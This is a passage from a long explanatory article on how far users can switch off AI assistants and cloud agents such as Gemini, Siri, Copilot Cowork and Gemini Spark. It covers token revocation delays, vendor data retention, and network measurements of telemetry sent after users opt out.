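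Google then told Android Authority that the change would let people use Gemini for everyday tasks, such as sending a message or setting a timer, without turning on Gemini Apps Activity. Before the change, people who refused to have their conversations saved could not use Gemini for these tasks. On that reading, the change helped people who cared about privacy.

This is a fair defence, but it leaves out people who had turned off the activity setting to keep Gemini away from their phone and messaging apps. The setting had worked as an off-switch for them, perhaps without Google intending it, but after 7 July it no longer did. 9to5Google explained that users could instead switch off each of the four connections under "Apps" in Gemini's own menu, and that connections already switched off would stay off.

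According to Neowin's *Google can now read your WhatsApp messages, here's how to stop it*, Google said that Gemini could not normally read or summarise WhatsApp messages but might see them with the help of Google Assistant or the Utilities connection. A user who wanted to prevent this therefore had to switch off Utilities as well as WhatsApp.

Google has since renamed the activity setting Keep Activity, but the rule still applies. According to Google's current instructions, Gemini can make WhatsApp calls and send messages with Keep Activity off. The setting determines whether Google saves activity, while the list of connected apps determines what Gemini can do on the phone.

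### SafetyCore, a component that arrived without a prompt

Google can add an AI component to phones without asking their owners, as it did with Android System SafetyCore. SafetyCore is not an assistant and cannot act on a user's files or accounts.

Google began distributing SafetyCore in October 2024. Malwarebytes' *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* (2025) found no mention of it in that month's Android security bulletin, and Google explained its purpose only some weeks later, in a blog post about Google Messages. Many owners noticed it in February 2025. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* reported more than a billion installations and noted that the app has no interface or settings of its own.

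Android System SafetyCore classifies content for other apps. It was first used for Sensitive Content Warnings in Google Messages, an optional feature that blurs images that may contain nudity before the user views them. 9to5Google reported that SafetyCore processes the images on the device and that messages remain end-to-end encrypted. Google says in *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* that SafetyCore is active only when an app asks it to classify something, and that it sends neither the content nor the results to Google.

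If that is accurate, SafetyCore does not search a photo library by itself, and headlines about scanning phones for nudes were misleading. heise online's *Android System SafetyCore* also said that it was not malware, but accepted that some people might not want to keep it. The stronger complaint is that SafetyCore was installed without asking phone owners, although they could decline the Google Messages warnings that depend on it.

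Google recommends keeping SafetyCore installed, which implies that users can remove it. Google does not say whether a later update will reinstall it.

### Apple and Google by level of off

The table applies the seven levels to an ordinary owner's device, except where it mentions an organisation.

| Level | Siri and Apple Intelligence | Gemini on Android | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Turn off "Hey Siri" | Choose another default assistant, or none | Which other buttons and menus still open the assistant |
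| Stopped | No lasting control; macOS and iOS restart their own background programs | Force stop, until the user or another app opens it | Whether system components also stop |
| Disabled | "Turn Off Siri" for the assistant; Screen Time for individual AI features | Disable the Gemini app, and perhaps the Google app | Whether Siri Suggestions stop with Siri; which AI features have no restriction |
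| Removed | Not available for Siri; no official way to remove the models in version 27 | Uninstall Gemini where the phone allows it; AICore stays | When either system deletes unused models |
| Barred from return | Organisations can block individual features; RemoveMacAI blocks known models on a Mac | Organisations can block the app on phones they manage | Whether official restrictions also stop model downloads |
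| Revoked | No separate switch; Siri Classic avoids Private Cloud Compute | Switching off connected apps limits Gemini on the phone, but the account still works on the website | Which cloud features continue after the device's own switches are off |
| Erased | Turning off Siri and Dictation deletes transcripts on the device | Requires separate deletion in the Google account | Whether turning off Siri alone deletes the transcripts |

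## What keeps running in the cloud?

Uninstalling an assistant has the least effect when the program on the computer is only an interface to it. In a split agent, the computer displays the conversation and approval requests. The vendor's servers hold the model, the agent's memory of earlier tasks, its schedule and the credentials it uses to reach mail or files. Because a server starts each task, the agent needs no service, scheduled task or other form of persistence on the computer.

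### Agents that work while the computer is off

Gemini Spark is Google's beta agent for paying users of the Gemini app. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, it runs in the cloud and keeps working when the user's device is off. It can run a task every hour or every Monday, when an email that matches a filter arrives, or when there is news on a chosen topic. One account can have up to 50 active schedules. Google doesn't yet offer Spark in the EEA, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria.

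When a task involves websites, Spark can use either Chrome on the user's computer, which must stay awake, or a remote browser on Google's servers. If the user shuts the computer down before the task is finished, Spark may continue in the remote browser, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Google also warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

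Google's instructions conflict on whether schedules run when the user's device is off. The second guide says they don't, but the first is probably right, since it explains where Spark runs and the remote browser would make little sense otherwise. A user can check by scheduling a harmless task, such as a news summary, for a time when every device is off.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork writes documents, sends email and manages calendars. It is generally available for work accounts and in preview for personal ones. Pulse 2.0's *Microsoft: Copilot Cowork Introduced To Turn AI Requests Into Automated Workplace Actions* reports that its tasks run in a protected area of Microsoft's cloud and continue as the user moves between devices. If the connection drops, Cowork keeps the progress it made in the meantime, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*. It can also do some web tasks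 in Edge on the user's PC, which presumably must be on for those steps.

Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks* describes a similar preview feature that can browse websites, create files and send a weekly email on a schedule. Autopilot was still in private preview in September 2026, so few people had an Autopilot agent to cancel. The virtual PCs of Windows 365 for Agents also run in the cloud.

Users may soon start cloud tasks without choosing an agent. In *Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*, Microsoft said that Copilot would soon automatically route each request to a chat, a Cowork task or a coding job.

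### Where to cancel each one

| Product | Where to cancel scheduled work | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | In the Gemini web app, "Switch to Spark", then "Schedules"; or turn Spark off in its settings | If the user turns Spark off: paused schedules, tasks, chats and files |
| Copilot Cowork | The "Scheduled" tab in the list of tasks, or the "Scheduled" section of the side panel | Connections to other services, past tasks and files |
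| Copilot Tasks | The Tasks view in Copilot | Connections, task memory and any saved cookies, each with its own control |
| Windows 365 for Agents | The product that gives the agent its tasks; an administrator can also withdraw the virtual PC | Anything the agent saved elsewhere |

Turning Spark off pauses its schedules, and turning it back on resumes them. Someone who tries Spark again after six months could restart a forgotten daily task, so it is safer to delete the schedules first. Deleting a task's conversation also deletes its schedules. Cancelling the subscription pauses schedules too, but tasks already in progress will finish. Google treats "scheduled actions" in ordinary Gemini chats as a separate feature, so users should check for those too.

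Spark's off-switch also deletes the data its remote browser and remote computer have saved, and on a Mac it ends Spark's access to local folders. Among the levels of off, this is "disabled" and partly "erased".

Disconnecting a connector in Cowork removes its access to the account, while toggling it off leaves the connection in place for later, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*. Removing a plugin, which can add connectors, takes effect only in the next conversation. Cowork's tasks can last for hours, so a task that is already running may be able to use the plugin for some time.

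Scheduled tasks are also easy to forget. Cowork normally asks before it sends an email or changes an account, but for a recurring task it may collect the approvals at the start so it can run unattended. After that, no prompt reminds the user that the task exists. Brink's *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026) describes a Windows 11 switch that lets Cowork open tabs, take screenshots and use web pages automatically. Users who turn it off should still check the "Scheduled" tab, because the switch controls how Cowork acts and may not cancel scheduled tasks.

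Administrators can exclude people from Copilot by adding them to a security group. Microsoft also lists blocking the automatic installation of the Copilot app as a way to manage Cowork, but that alone would not end access, because employees can reach Cowork in a browser or on a phone.

### What an uninstalled agent can do between 12:00 and 13:00

Deleting a schedule keeps new tasks from starting but doesn't revoke the agent's credentials. Their lifetime depends on the vendor, and Microsoft documents its rules for work and school accounts in detail.

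These accounts sign in through Microsoft Entra ID, which gives the agent an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token with each request to a service such as mail. The service normally checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting Entra ID to see whether anything has changed, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains.

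According to Microsoft, an access token lasts one hour by default, though the default varies with the app and the service. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the normal range as 60 to 90 minutes. When the token expires, the agent presents its refresh token to Entra ID, which checks whether the user still has permission and, if so, issues a new pair of tokens.

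Suppose an employee uninstalls a split agent at 12:00. The agent's server still has a refresh token and an access token for the employee's mail that is valid until 13:00. The table compares what happens if no one takes further action with what happens if an administrator revokes the employee's refresh tokens at 12:10. The last column adds continuous access evaluation (CAE), a system in which Entra ID notifies other services of important account changes.

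| Time | Uninstalled only | Refresh tokens revoked at 12:10 | Revoked at 12:10, with CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The agent can still read and send mail | The agent can still read and send mail | The agent can still read and send mail |
| 12:10 | No change | The access token still works | Entra ID notifies the mail service |
| 12:25 | No change | The access token still works | The mail service should be refusing the token by now |
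| 13:00 | The agent gets new tokens | Entra ID refuses to renew the token, and access ends | Access has already ended |
| 14:00 | The agent renews its tokens again | No access | No access |

In the first column, access has no set end because each renewal also supplies a new refresh token. Revoking the refresh tokens limits the remaining access to 50 minutes in this example, and CAE reduces that to 15 minutes or less. If the only copies of the tokens had been on the laptop and the uninstaller had deleted them, the agent would have lost access at 12:00, even though the tokens were still valid.

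CAE doesn't help in the first column because uninstalling an app does not trigger it. Microsoft lists five kinds of event that do:

- someone deletes or disables the account;
- someone changes or resets the password;
- someone turns on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in;
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens;
- Microsoft's security software rates the user as high risk.

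The 15 minutes in the table is the longest delay Microsoft says users may see. The security firm ERNW, which publishes Insinuator, measured how long four Microsoft services took to refuse a token after such events. SharePoint Online and Teams mostly took 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange Online, the mail service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, an interface that many apps use to reach Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW ran each test only three times and checked every ten seconds, so the figures are rough, but all are well below an hour.

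### Where fast revocation does not work

ERNW examined access tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that 33, or about 4.5%, supported Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE). Even for those services, an app has to request a CAE token each time, and some of Microsoft's own apps often requested ordinary ones. ERNW also found no public way for other companies to add CAE to their services, so an agent's access to a project-management site or an online shop depends on that site's own rules.

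CAE also allows access tokens to last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this makes apps more stable without weakening security, since an important event will end the token early. That is reasonable for a stolen password or a dismissed employee, but uninstalling an agent doesn't end its token. An agent that received a 28-hour token at noon could use it until 16:00 the next day, even after losing its refresh token. Only 7 of the 33 services issued these longer tokens. Administrators can return token lifetimes to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

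Agents that use websites also collect session cookies, small files that keep a browser signed in. Entra ID cannot directly revoke a cookie that another site issued. Spark's remote browser saves cookies for later tasks, and deleting the browser's data in Spark's settings signs it out of every site. If the user allows it, Copilot Tasks keeps some cookies for up to 30 days, but the user can delete them sooner in Copilot's privacy settings.

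Password managers have begun to offer partial protection. 1Password's *Introducing 1Password for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent asks to sign in, the user approves, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to the agent, so the agent can't reuse it elsewhere. But the website would normally still give the agent's browser a session cookie, so refusing the next sign-in request may not end the current session.

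Some software runs under its own identity, called a service principal, rather than a user's. Revoking an employee's tokens does not affect an agent that runs this way, so an administrator has to act on the agent's own identity. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses Microsoft's August 2026 guidance on using continuous access evaluation (CAE) to do this.

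Home users have no administrator to revoke tokens for them, but they can unlink connectors in Copilot's settings or disconnect apps in Gemini's. Many other services list the apps with access to an account. Removing the agent from those lists is worth doing before uninstalling it, while the user still remembers which services it was connected to.

### Settings that follow the user to another device

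Some settings, called roaming settings, belong to an account and apply wherever the user signs in. One example is Gemini's Keep Activity setting, which controls whether Google saves conversations. Turning it off also makes some connected apps, such as Google Workspace, unavailable to Gemini. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning it back on restores Gemini's access to the apps that were connected before, so a user who wants that access to end permanently should disconnect each app.

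Sync can also bring an assistant to a new computer. Windows Backup saves a user's pinned apps, settings and Wi-Fi passwords so they can be restored on another PC. If the backup includes an assistant's icon, the icon may reappear on the new PC, and if the assistant is a Microsoft Store app, Windows can install it when the user clicks the icon. Chrome and Edge can reinstall synced extensions when someone signs in to the browser and turns on sync.

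The blocks described in earlier sections generally don't transfer with the user's account. An AppLocker rule or a Registry value set for a whole PC stays on that PC, and a replacement won't have it unless an organisation applies the same policy there. A home user who replaces a laptop may therefore get the assistant's icon back without the setting that stopped the assistant from running.

#### OneDrive's new way to refuse

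OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage service, is an example of a default that users could postpone but not easily refuse. Windows 11 has shown some users a full-screen prompt to back up their files, with the choices "Continue" and "Remind me in 3 days". During a new installation, the choices were "Continue" and "Skip for now", and the prompt could still return.

On 30 August 2026, Windows Latest reported a third choice, "Opt out of backup", in a prompt on two PCs with Windows 11 version 25H2. According to *Windows 11 will now let you "Opt out of backup" to OneDrive*, neither PC had the OneDrive sync program. Removing OneDrive had not stopped Windows from promoting it, because the prompt came from Windows Backup.

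TechSpot's *Windows may finally take no for an answer* (2026) noted that Microsoft had not confirmed the change and that its 27 August update notes did not mention the button. Microsoft may have turned it on with a server-side feature flag. The button had also appeared on at least one PC in 2025. In March of that year, a Microsoft support representative said that choosing it would not delete files already in OneDrive or change sync settings. It doesn't uninstall OneDrive either, so a user who refuses the offer may still have to turn off an existing backup.

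Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft finally lets Windows 11 users say NO to OneDrive backup*, welcomed the opt-out button but criticised its design. "Continue" is a large blue button, while the opt-out looks like plain text until the user moves the pointer over it. It is also unclear whether the refusal applies to one PC or every PC with the same Microsoft account, though OneDrive has a separate folder-backup setting that covers all of an account's Windows devices.

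Backup also affects what a cloud agent can read. Cowork normally cannot open files stored only on a PC, but it can work with files in OneDrive. If a user accepts the backup prompt and Windows copies the Documents folder to OneDrive, Cowork can work with those documents too. A user who wants to keep files away from Cowork should therefore check both Cowork's settings and what OneDrive backs up.

### What the vendors keep afterwards

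Switching an assistant off usually affects future conversations and leaves the old ones in storage. The retention periods vary widely, even within one product.

| Data | How long the vendor keeps it |
|---|---|
| Gemini chats with Keep Activity on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion |
| Gemini chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours |
| Gemini chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to three years |
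| Cookies saved for Copilot Tasks | Up to 30 days |
| Logs and screenshots from Cowork and Copilot Tasks | "Limited periods" |
| Siri request data | Up to two years |

With Keep Activity off, Google uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its answers and keeps the chat for 72 hours, partly in case of a system failure. It does not use these chats to train its models unless the user sends feedback. Feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them, and Google keeps reviewed material for up to three years. Human reviewers may also see chats for safety reasons while Keep Activity is off.

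Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the user's identity, but deleting the account's Gemini history then doesn't delete the reviewed copies. If a person used Gemini in January and turned off Keep Activity in February, Google could still keep a January conversation for up to three years.

People who use Gemini as an agent cannot have the 72-hour limit, because Spark requires Keep Activity to be on. If they turn Keep Activity off later, the data in Spark's remote browser and remote computer stays until they delete it separately or turn Spark off. For work and school accounts, the administrator controls the Gemini activity settings, and Google acknowledges that employees may be unable to see how long their chats are kept.

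Microsoft is less specific about its agents. Its guides to Cowork and Copilot Tasks do not specify how many days task logs or screenshots are kept, so users cannot tell when this data will be deleted. In 2025, Microsoft kept ordinary conversations in the consumer version of Copilot for 18 months by default, and users could delete them earlier. Organisations can set their own retention rules for work accounts and may have legal reasons to keep conversations that an employee would prefer to delete.

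Siri's two-year and Gemini's 18-month retention periods are not directly comparable. Apple's limit covers the request details described earlier, such as whether a request succeeded, while Gemini's history contains whole conversations.

All these periods are the vendors' own statements, and proving that a company has deleted something is much harder than reading its policy.

### How Amazon withdrew an Echo setting

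Vendors can also remove the switch. Amazon used to offer a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" in the United States on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. When it was on, the device converted speech to text and sent Amazon only the text.

In March 2025, Amazon emailed customers who used the setting to say it would end on 28 March. Amazon said it was adding generative AI features to its assistant, Alexa, that relied on processing in its cloud. If customers did nothing, Amazon would switch them to the "Don't save recordings" setting. The speaker would then send their voice recordings to Amazon, which said it would delete them after processing.

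Amazon's reason is plausible, since a small speaker cannot run a large language model. But the old setting already sent text to the cloud, and a language model can answer from text. Amazon could probably have kept the option with fewer features, although that would have meant maintaining a second way of handling speech for a few older device models.

The two settings sound alike, but under the first, Amazon never received the recording. The protection offered by the second depends on what Amazon does with the recording after receiving it, which an owner at home cannot observe. Owners who didn't accept the change could mute the microphone or unplug the speaker, but either choice meant giving up voice control.

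## What do measurements find after data collection is turned off?

The owner of an Echo cannot see what happens on Amazon's servers, but anyone who controls the network can monitor the traffic leaving a device. Government agencies and university researchers have done this with Windows PCs and phones, in several cases after opting out of data sharing. They studied telemetry, not agents, and newer versions have replaced most of the software they tested.

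### What a traffic capture can show

The simplest way to capture a device's network traffic requires only a router, or a laptop that shares its internet connection with the device. The capture shows which servers the device contacts, when, and how much data goes in each direction. Encryption hides the contents, so a crash report and a user's question to an assistant could look much the same.

To read the contents, a researcher has to intercept the connection between the device and the server. In *Mobile Handset Privacy*, Leith (2021) did this at Trinity College Dublin by connecting an iPhone and an Android phone to a Wi-Fi network he controlled. When a phone tried to reach a server, a program called mitmdump answered in the server's place with a fake certificate. It decrypted and recorded the data, then passed it on to the real server.

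Many system programs check the certificate and end the connection if it isn't the one they expect. To get past these checks, Leith had to jailbreak the iPhone and root the Android phone, removing the makers' restrictions on changing the system. Recent iPhones have no suitable jailbreak, so researchers can study only old models this way. Microsoft also protects Windows diagnostic connections with a certificate check.

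Decrypted data can still be hard to understand. Apple's location services use a compact format that identifies each data field by number, not name. Leith (2026), in *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, asked two AI models to work out the names and types from Apple's software. Claude Opus 4.8 got 86% of 7,788 fields right and OpenAI's Codex got 75%. Most of the mistakes caused no error message. Decoding one group of eight captured messages with Claude's version lost 70% of the values without warning. So Leith had Claude write a decoding program instead and checked it against test files with known answers.

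An empty capture is harder to interpret than a full one, because a device may save data and send it after the researcher has stopped recording.

### DiagTrack and the Windows diagnostic levels

Most of the research on Windows concerns one service, Connected User Experiences and Telemetry, usually called DiagTrack. It runs inside svchost.exe, a program that hosts many Windows services, so its name may not be obvious in a list of running processes. According to *Forensic analysis of the Windows telemetry for diagnostics* (2020), it usually sends data every 15 minutes, depending on power and network settings, and saves data on the PC in .rbs files. Slides from the security conference TROOPERS (2019) describe a two-way connection that also lets Microsoft's servers control how the service behaves.

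Windows 10 had four diagnostic levels, and Windows 11 has three. Microsoft's *Changes to Windows diagnostic data collection* gives the new names. The table also shows how many event sources (parts of Windows that supply telemetry) researchers counted at each level in an early version of Windows 10.

| Windows 10 level | Event sources in build 1607 | Windows 11 level |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 4 | Diagnostic data off |
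| Basic | 410 | Required |
| Enhanced | 418 | None; an upgraded PC moves to Required |
| Full | 422 | Optional |

On Windows 10, only the Enterprise, Education and Server editions could use the lowest data collection level, and an administrator had to set it through a policy or the Registry. Home and Pro users could not set it below Basic.

Even on the right edition, an administrator who wants to turn telemetry off has to *enable* the policy, which was named "Allow Telemetry", and then choose level 0. Because of the name, an administrator might reasonably set it to "Disabled" instead, which only returns the choice to the user's own setting.

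### The German tests of Windows 10

The event-source counts come from *SiSyPHuS Win10*, a study that the security firm ERNW carried out for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). ERNW examined the German-language, 64-bit version of Windows 10 build 1607, in an edition meant for long-term use without new features.

Moving from Full to Basic removed only 12 of the 422 sources, or about 3%. The researchers found no link between the number of sources and the amount or quality of the telemetry, so the 3% drop doesn't measure the change in data sent.

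They also found that Microsoft could change what a level such as "Basic" covered while the PC was running, without telling the user. Microsoft controlled a file on the PC that listed the sources for each level, and updated it frequently. BornCity's *Windows 10 is a Privacy Accident*, a summary of the study, adds that the service loaded new configuration data several times an hour.

DiagTrack could also run extra tools to gather information, including a full copy of the PC's memory. The researchers could not make it run arbitrary code this way. They found that the service's ability to run programs had grown significantly from build 1607 to build 1809.

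ERNW later tested Windows 10 version 21H2 at the lowest telemetry level. BSI's *Deaktivierung der Telemetriekomponente in Windows 10 21H2* (2022) ("Disabling the telemetry component in Windows 10 21H2") reports that DiagTrack sent nothing over the network in 48 hours. This matched Microsoft's description of the setting, which had changed since the first study. Microsoft had earlier said that the lowest level only reduced the data sent, and administrators had to disable other services, such as Windows Update, to reduce it further.

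The setting stopped Windows from sending telemetry, but Windows still collected it and saved it on the PC. The test lasted only two days and covered one service, so it doesn't show that the PC sent no data at all.

Similarly, disabling DiagTrack in version 21H2 does not stop a separate logging session from collecting data. The session writes the data to a file, which DiagTrack sends if someone turns the service back on. To stop both collection and sending, an administrator has to disable the service, turn off the logging session in the Registry, delete any saved log files and restart the PC.

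Stopping the DiagTrack service used to end local logging too. An administrator who followed the older instructions on Windows version 21H2 would have left the main data collection running. A firewall rule can instead block DiagTrack's outgoing traffic, but this also lets local logging continue.

### The Dutch regulator's findings and Microsoft's changes

According to Redmond Channel Partner (2017), the Dutch data protection authority examined the Windows 10 editions that ordinary users got, Home and Pro, in the Anniversary Update and the Creators Update. It concluded that Microsoft did not explain how it used the data it collected clearly enough for users to give valid consent through the settings.

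Under Windows 10's default settings, Microsoft continuously collected data about the apps people used and the websites they visited in its Edge browser. This doesn't show what Windows sent after a user chose the lowest available level of data collection. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog says Windows 10 breaks Dutch law* (2017) reported that Windows 10 was running on more than four million active devices in the Netherlands.

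The regulator also found that a Windows update did not necessarily keep a user's earlier privacy choices, according to UNC School of Law's *The Netherlands Finds Microsoft in Violation of Privacy Law*. Microsoft denied many of the findings but told the regulator it wanted to end all violations.

The regulator's researchers ran their own tests, but they needed an internal Microsoft tool for some of the technical data because users could not access the telemetry on their own PCs. Windows now includes a Diagnostic Data Viewer, which displays the data while it is running but does not show earlier data. This is an improvement, although anyone who uses the viewer still relies on a Microsoft program.

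Microsoft changed its data collection after the investigation. IT Pro's *Dutch data regulator warns Windows 10 still breaches user privacy* reports that the regulator found "concrete improvements" in a follow-up check and that Microsoft had kept its agreements. In the same check, the regulator found a new problem, which was that Microsoft was remotely collecting other data from Home and Pro users.

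### What carries over to Windows 11 and Copilot

The BSI and Dutch results do not establish what Windows 11 or Copilot sends. Microsoft has renamed the diagnostic data levels, and the name "Diagnostic data off" now suggests the result ERNW measured on 21H2, but ERNW ran that test on Windows 10.

Microsoft's *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows* describes what each level of Windows 11 diagnostic data is supposed to cover. Required data includes the device's settings, its installed apps and whether it is working properly. Optional data can add browsing history, app use and the contents of memory after a crash, which may include parts of a file the user had open. Microsoft says it may change the specific items it collects. It also warns that the "Delete diagnostic data" button doesn't delete data linked to the user's Microsoft account or stop the PC from sending more.

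Copilot has to be measured separately. The diagnostic setting applies to Windows but only some of Microsoft's apps, according to Center for Internet Security guidance reproduced by Tenable. BornCity's summary of the German study noted that programs such as Office could record and send telemetry without DiagTrack. If Copilot does the same, it could still send data to Microsoft when DiagTrack sends none.

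### Two phones left idle in 2021

In a 2021 study, Leith tested an iPhone 8 running iOS 13.6.1 and a Google Pixel 2 running Android 10. To mimic a busy user who cares about privacy, Leith declined every prompt to share data and left the other settings unchanged. The phones then sat untouched on their chargers for several days. Leith repeated the test with the user signed in and signed out, and with location on and off.

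| Measurement | iPhone 8 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between connections to the maker while idle | 264 seconds | 255 seconds |
| Data sent in 12 idle hours | 52 KB | About 1 MB |
| Data sent in the first 10 minutes after a factory reset | About 42 KB | About 1 MB |
| Average data per idle connection, calculated from the first two rows | About 0.3 KB | About 6 KB |

The two phones contacted their makers almost equally often, but the Pixel sent about 20 times as much data, a difference that counting connections alone would not have shown.

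Both phones sent telemetry even though Leith had refused it during setup. The Pixel sent it every 10 to 20 minutes. The phones also sent permanent identifiers, such as the hardware serial number and the IMEI, a number that identifies a handset to mobile networks. These identifiers can be used to link messages to each other and, once the user signs in to the app store, to a named person.

Pixel owners could prevent the vast majority of the sharing by disabling Google Play Services, the Play store and the YouTube app before connecting to a network, but many popular apps report problems when Play Services is off. Leith found no comparable option on the iPhone.

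The study tested only one iPhone and one Android phone, both modified for the test, and did not inspect push notifications. Much of Google's telemetry was unreadable even after decryption. iOS 13 and Android 10 are now many versions old, so the figures are best treated as historical.

#### Google's and Apple's objections

Google disputed the 20-fold difference and said Leith's method for measuring data volume was flawed. Leith followed up and learned that Google's figures included the packet headers and acknowledgements that any internet connection needs, whereas Leith had counted only the data inside the packets.

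Leith's measure is better for assessing privacy, since a packet header reveals little about the user beyond an IP address. But counting headers may explain why Google arrived at a smaller ratio. The phones connected about equally often, so headers would probably add similar amounts to both totals and reduce the ratio between them.

A Google spokesperson also told The Record, in *Google collects 20 times more telemetry from Android devices than Apple* (2021), that phones send such data to stay secure and up to date, much as modern cars report on their parts. Apple said that the study mixed up several services and was mistaken about how Apple protects location data, and that it does not collect data that can be associated with individuals without their knowledge or consent. In these replies, neither company denied that the phones sent telemetry after the user had refused it.

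### Separating necessary traffic from telemetry

Google reasonably argues that a phone or PC with no traffic would be less safe. Microsoft gives two examples of connections that are on by default for good reason. Windows downloads new malware definitions and checks lists of security certificates that are no longer valid. A test that counts every connection as a broken promise would include these.

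Diagnostic reports go from the device to the vendor and mainly help the vendor find faults, even when the vendor calls them "required". The guidance that Tenable reproduces recommends the Required level of diagnostic data to organisations that use Windows Update, because Microsoft receives no information about failed updates when Windows diagnostic data is turned off. That is a sensible reason to send the reports, but it doesn't mean that a PC needs to send them to receive an update.

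Google made a similar distinction in Android in 2021. Next to the usage and diagnostics setting, it explained that the phone would still send information needed for essential services such as updates and security. Leith thought this "essential" collection was extensive and probably more than users would reasonably expect.

In *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, Leith (2026) blocked the data that the App Store was sending to Apple from an iPhone 8 running iOS 16.7.11. The data recorded the user's searches, taps and the apps and adverts they viewed, along with identifiers for the user and device. There was no setting to turn this collection off. With the transmissions blocked, the user could still search for, install and open apps.

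So the App Store did not need that data for its main functions. Apple may have other uses for it, such as finding bugs, and this kind of test cannot measure those. Leith argues that data for fixing bugs could be anonymous.

### An iPhone with location turned off

Leith's other 2026 study, the one that tested AI models as decoders, examined location services on the same iPhone model and iOS version. During setup, the test user turned location off and declined to share analytics. Leith then captured the phone's traffic for 27 hours.

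In that time geod, a background program that handles maps and location requests, made 299 connections. Of these, 88 carried telemetry. Another 97 sent Apple the hardware address of the Wi-Fi access point the phone was using. If Apple knows where that access point is, it can use the address to locate the phone to within tens of metres. The remaining connections included map downloads, configuration files and one weather request with a city-level location.

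The location switch still made a large difference, because the phone sent precise coordinates and sensor data only when location was on. Leith found no message from the location services that directly identified the user or the phone, but some telemetry carried random identifiers that could link its records over time. In later captures with location on, some of these identifiers were at least 106 days old.

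Apple says that users can "disable the sharing of Device Analytics altogether". Leith did not call the telemetry a breach of this promise, because Apple's description does not specify which services the setting covers. A user who chooses "Don't Share" therefore cannot tell from the description which services are covered.

The 88 telemetry connections are also a poor guide to an ordinary day, because the 27 hours in which they were counted came soon after a factory reset. In the next part of the experiment, when the phone stayed in one place with location on and the user signed in, Leith counted only 52 connections in 16 days. That is about three a day, compared with about three an hour at first. Since several things changed at once, the reset may not be the only reason for the drop.

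iOS 16 is old too, but Leith could partly check whether the findings still apply. All 739 data fields from these captures that belong to Apple's two main location formats still exist unchanged in iOS 27. An iPhone with iOS 27 therefore has the means to send the same data. Whether it does so with location off would take a new capture, for which Leith had no jailbreak.

### Data that Google stores on Android phones

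A capture of outgoing traffic can miss data that a company stores on the phone. *Cookies, Identifiers and Other Data That Google Silently Stores on Android Handsets* (Leith, 2025) examines what Google Play Services, the Play store and other preinstalled Google apps save on the phone.

Google's servers sent advertising cookies, tracking links and device identifiers to Android phones, which stored them even if the user had never opened a Google app. Google did not ask for consent and offered no opt-out. Trinity College Dublin's *Cookies, identifiers “silently stored” on Android phones by Google apps* (2025) described this as a new data protection concern.

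For the 2021 comparison, Leith refused telemetry and measured what the phone still sent. The 2025 study instead found data stored on the phone, with no switch for turning it off that could be tested. A stored identifier makes tracking possible, but its presence doesn't show how Google used it.

### Why telemetry is not evidence of an active agent

These telemetry findings alone do not show that an AI agent stayed active after someone turned it off. For example, a phone can look up its Wi-Fi network without running an AI model.

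Siri is the closest case. In Leith's 2021 iPhone measurements, Siri was off, but parsecd, a process associated with Siri, still contacted an Apple service. When the user typed a web address in Safari, the phone sent the address to that service too. This is a privacy problem, but it doesn't show that Siri was listening or carrying out tasks.

To connect traffic to an agent, a researcher would need to know which program sent it and what it contained, or find something the agent had done, such as changing a file. A lack of traffic doesn't prove that the agent is off either, because a capture on the home network would miss an agent working offline or on the vendor's servers.

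### Muted microphones and phones that are switched off

Researchers have found similar gaps in simpler controls. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) describes *Are You Really Muted?*, a 2022 study of mute buttons in video-meeting apps. Users saw the button as a privacy control, but various apps kept accessing the microphone while users were muted, and background audio data left some devices.

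"Audio data" doesn't necessarily mean recorded speech, since an app could send just the noise level. The apps may also have changed since 2022. The gap probably exists because a mute button inside an app is an instruction to that app, which keeps its permission to use the microphone. Withdrawing that permission in the operating system's settings is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the app's own code.

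*Evil Never Sleeps* (Classen and Reith, 2022) found that parts of an iPhone can keep running even after the user turns it off. On models that were recent at the time, the chips for Bluetooth, contactless payments and ultra-wideband (a short-range radio for measuring distance) stayed on.

Apple intended this. The Bluetooth signal lets an owner find a lost iPhone that is switched off, and after the battery runs low, the owner can still open a door or pay a fare with some cards in Apple's Wallet app. But the researchers also showed that an attacker could load malware onto a Bluetooth chip and have it run while the iPhone was off.

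iOS itself does not run in this state. Siri needs iOS, so turning off the iPhone does stop Siri on that phone, even though the phone is still sending a signal.

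## Can an agent be stopped in the middle of a task?

A user can usually stop an agent partway through a task, but ending its program may leave some of the work running and some of it half done. Closing a word processor ends nearly everything it was doing, because it mostly affects its own window and open files. An agent can start other programs, send requests to other computers and change hundreds of files in a row, and a stop has to deal with all of that.

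### What can continue after the program ends

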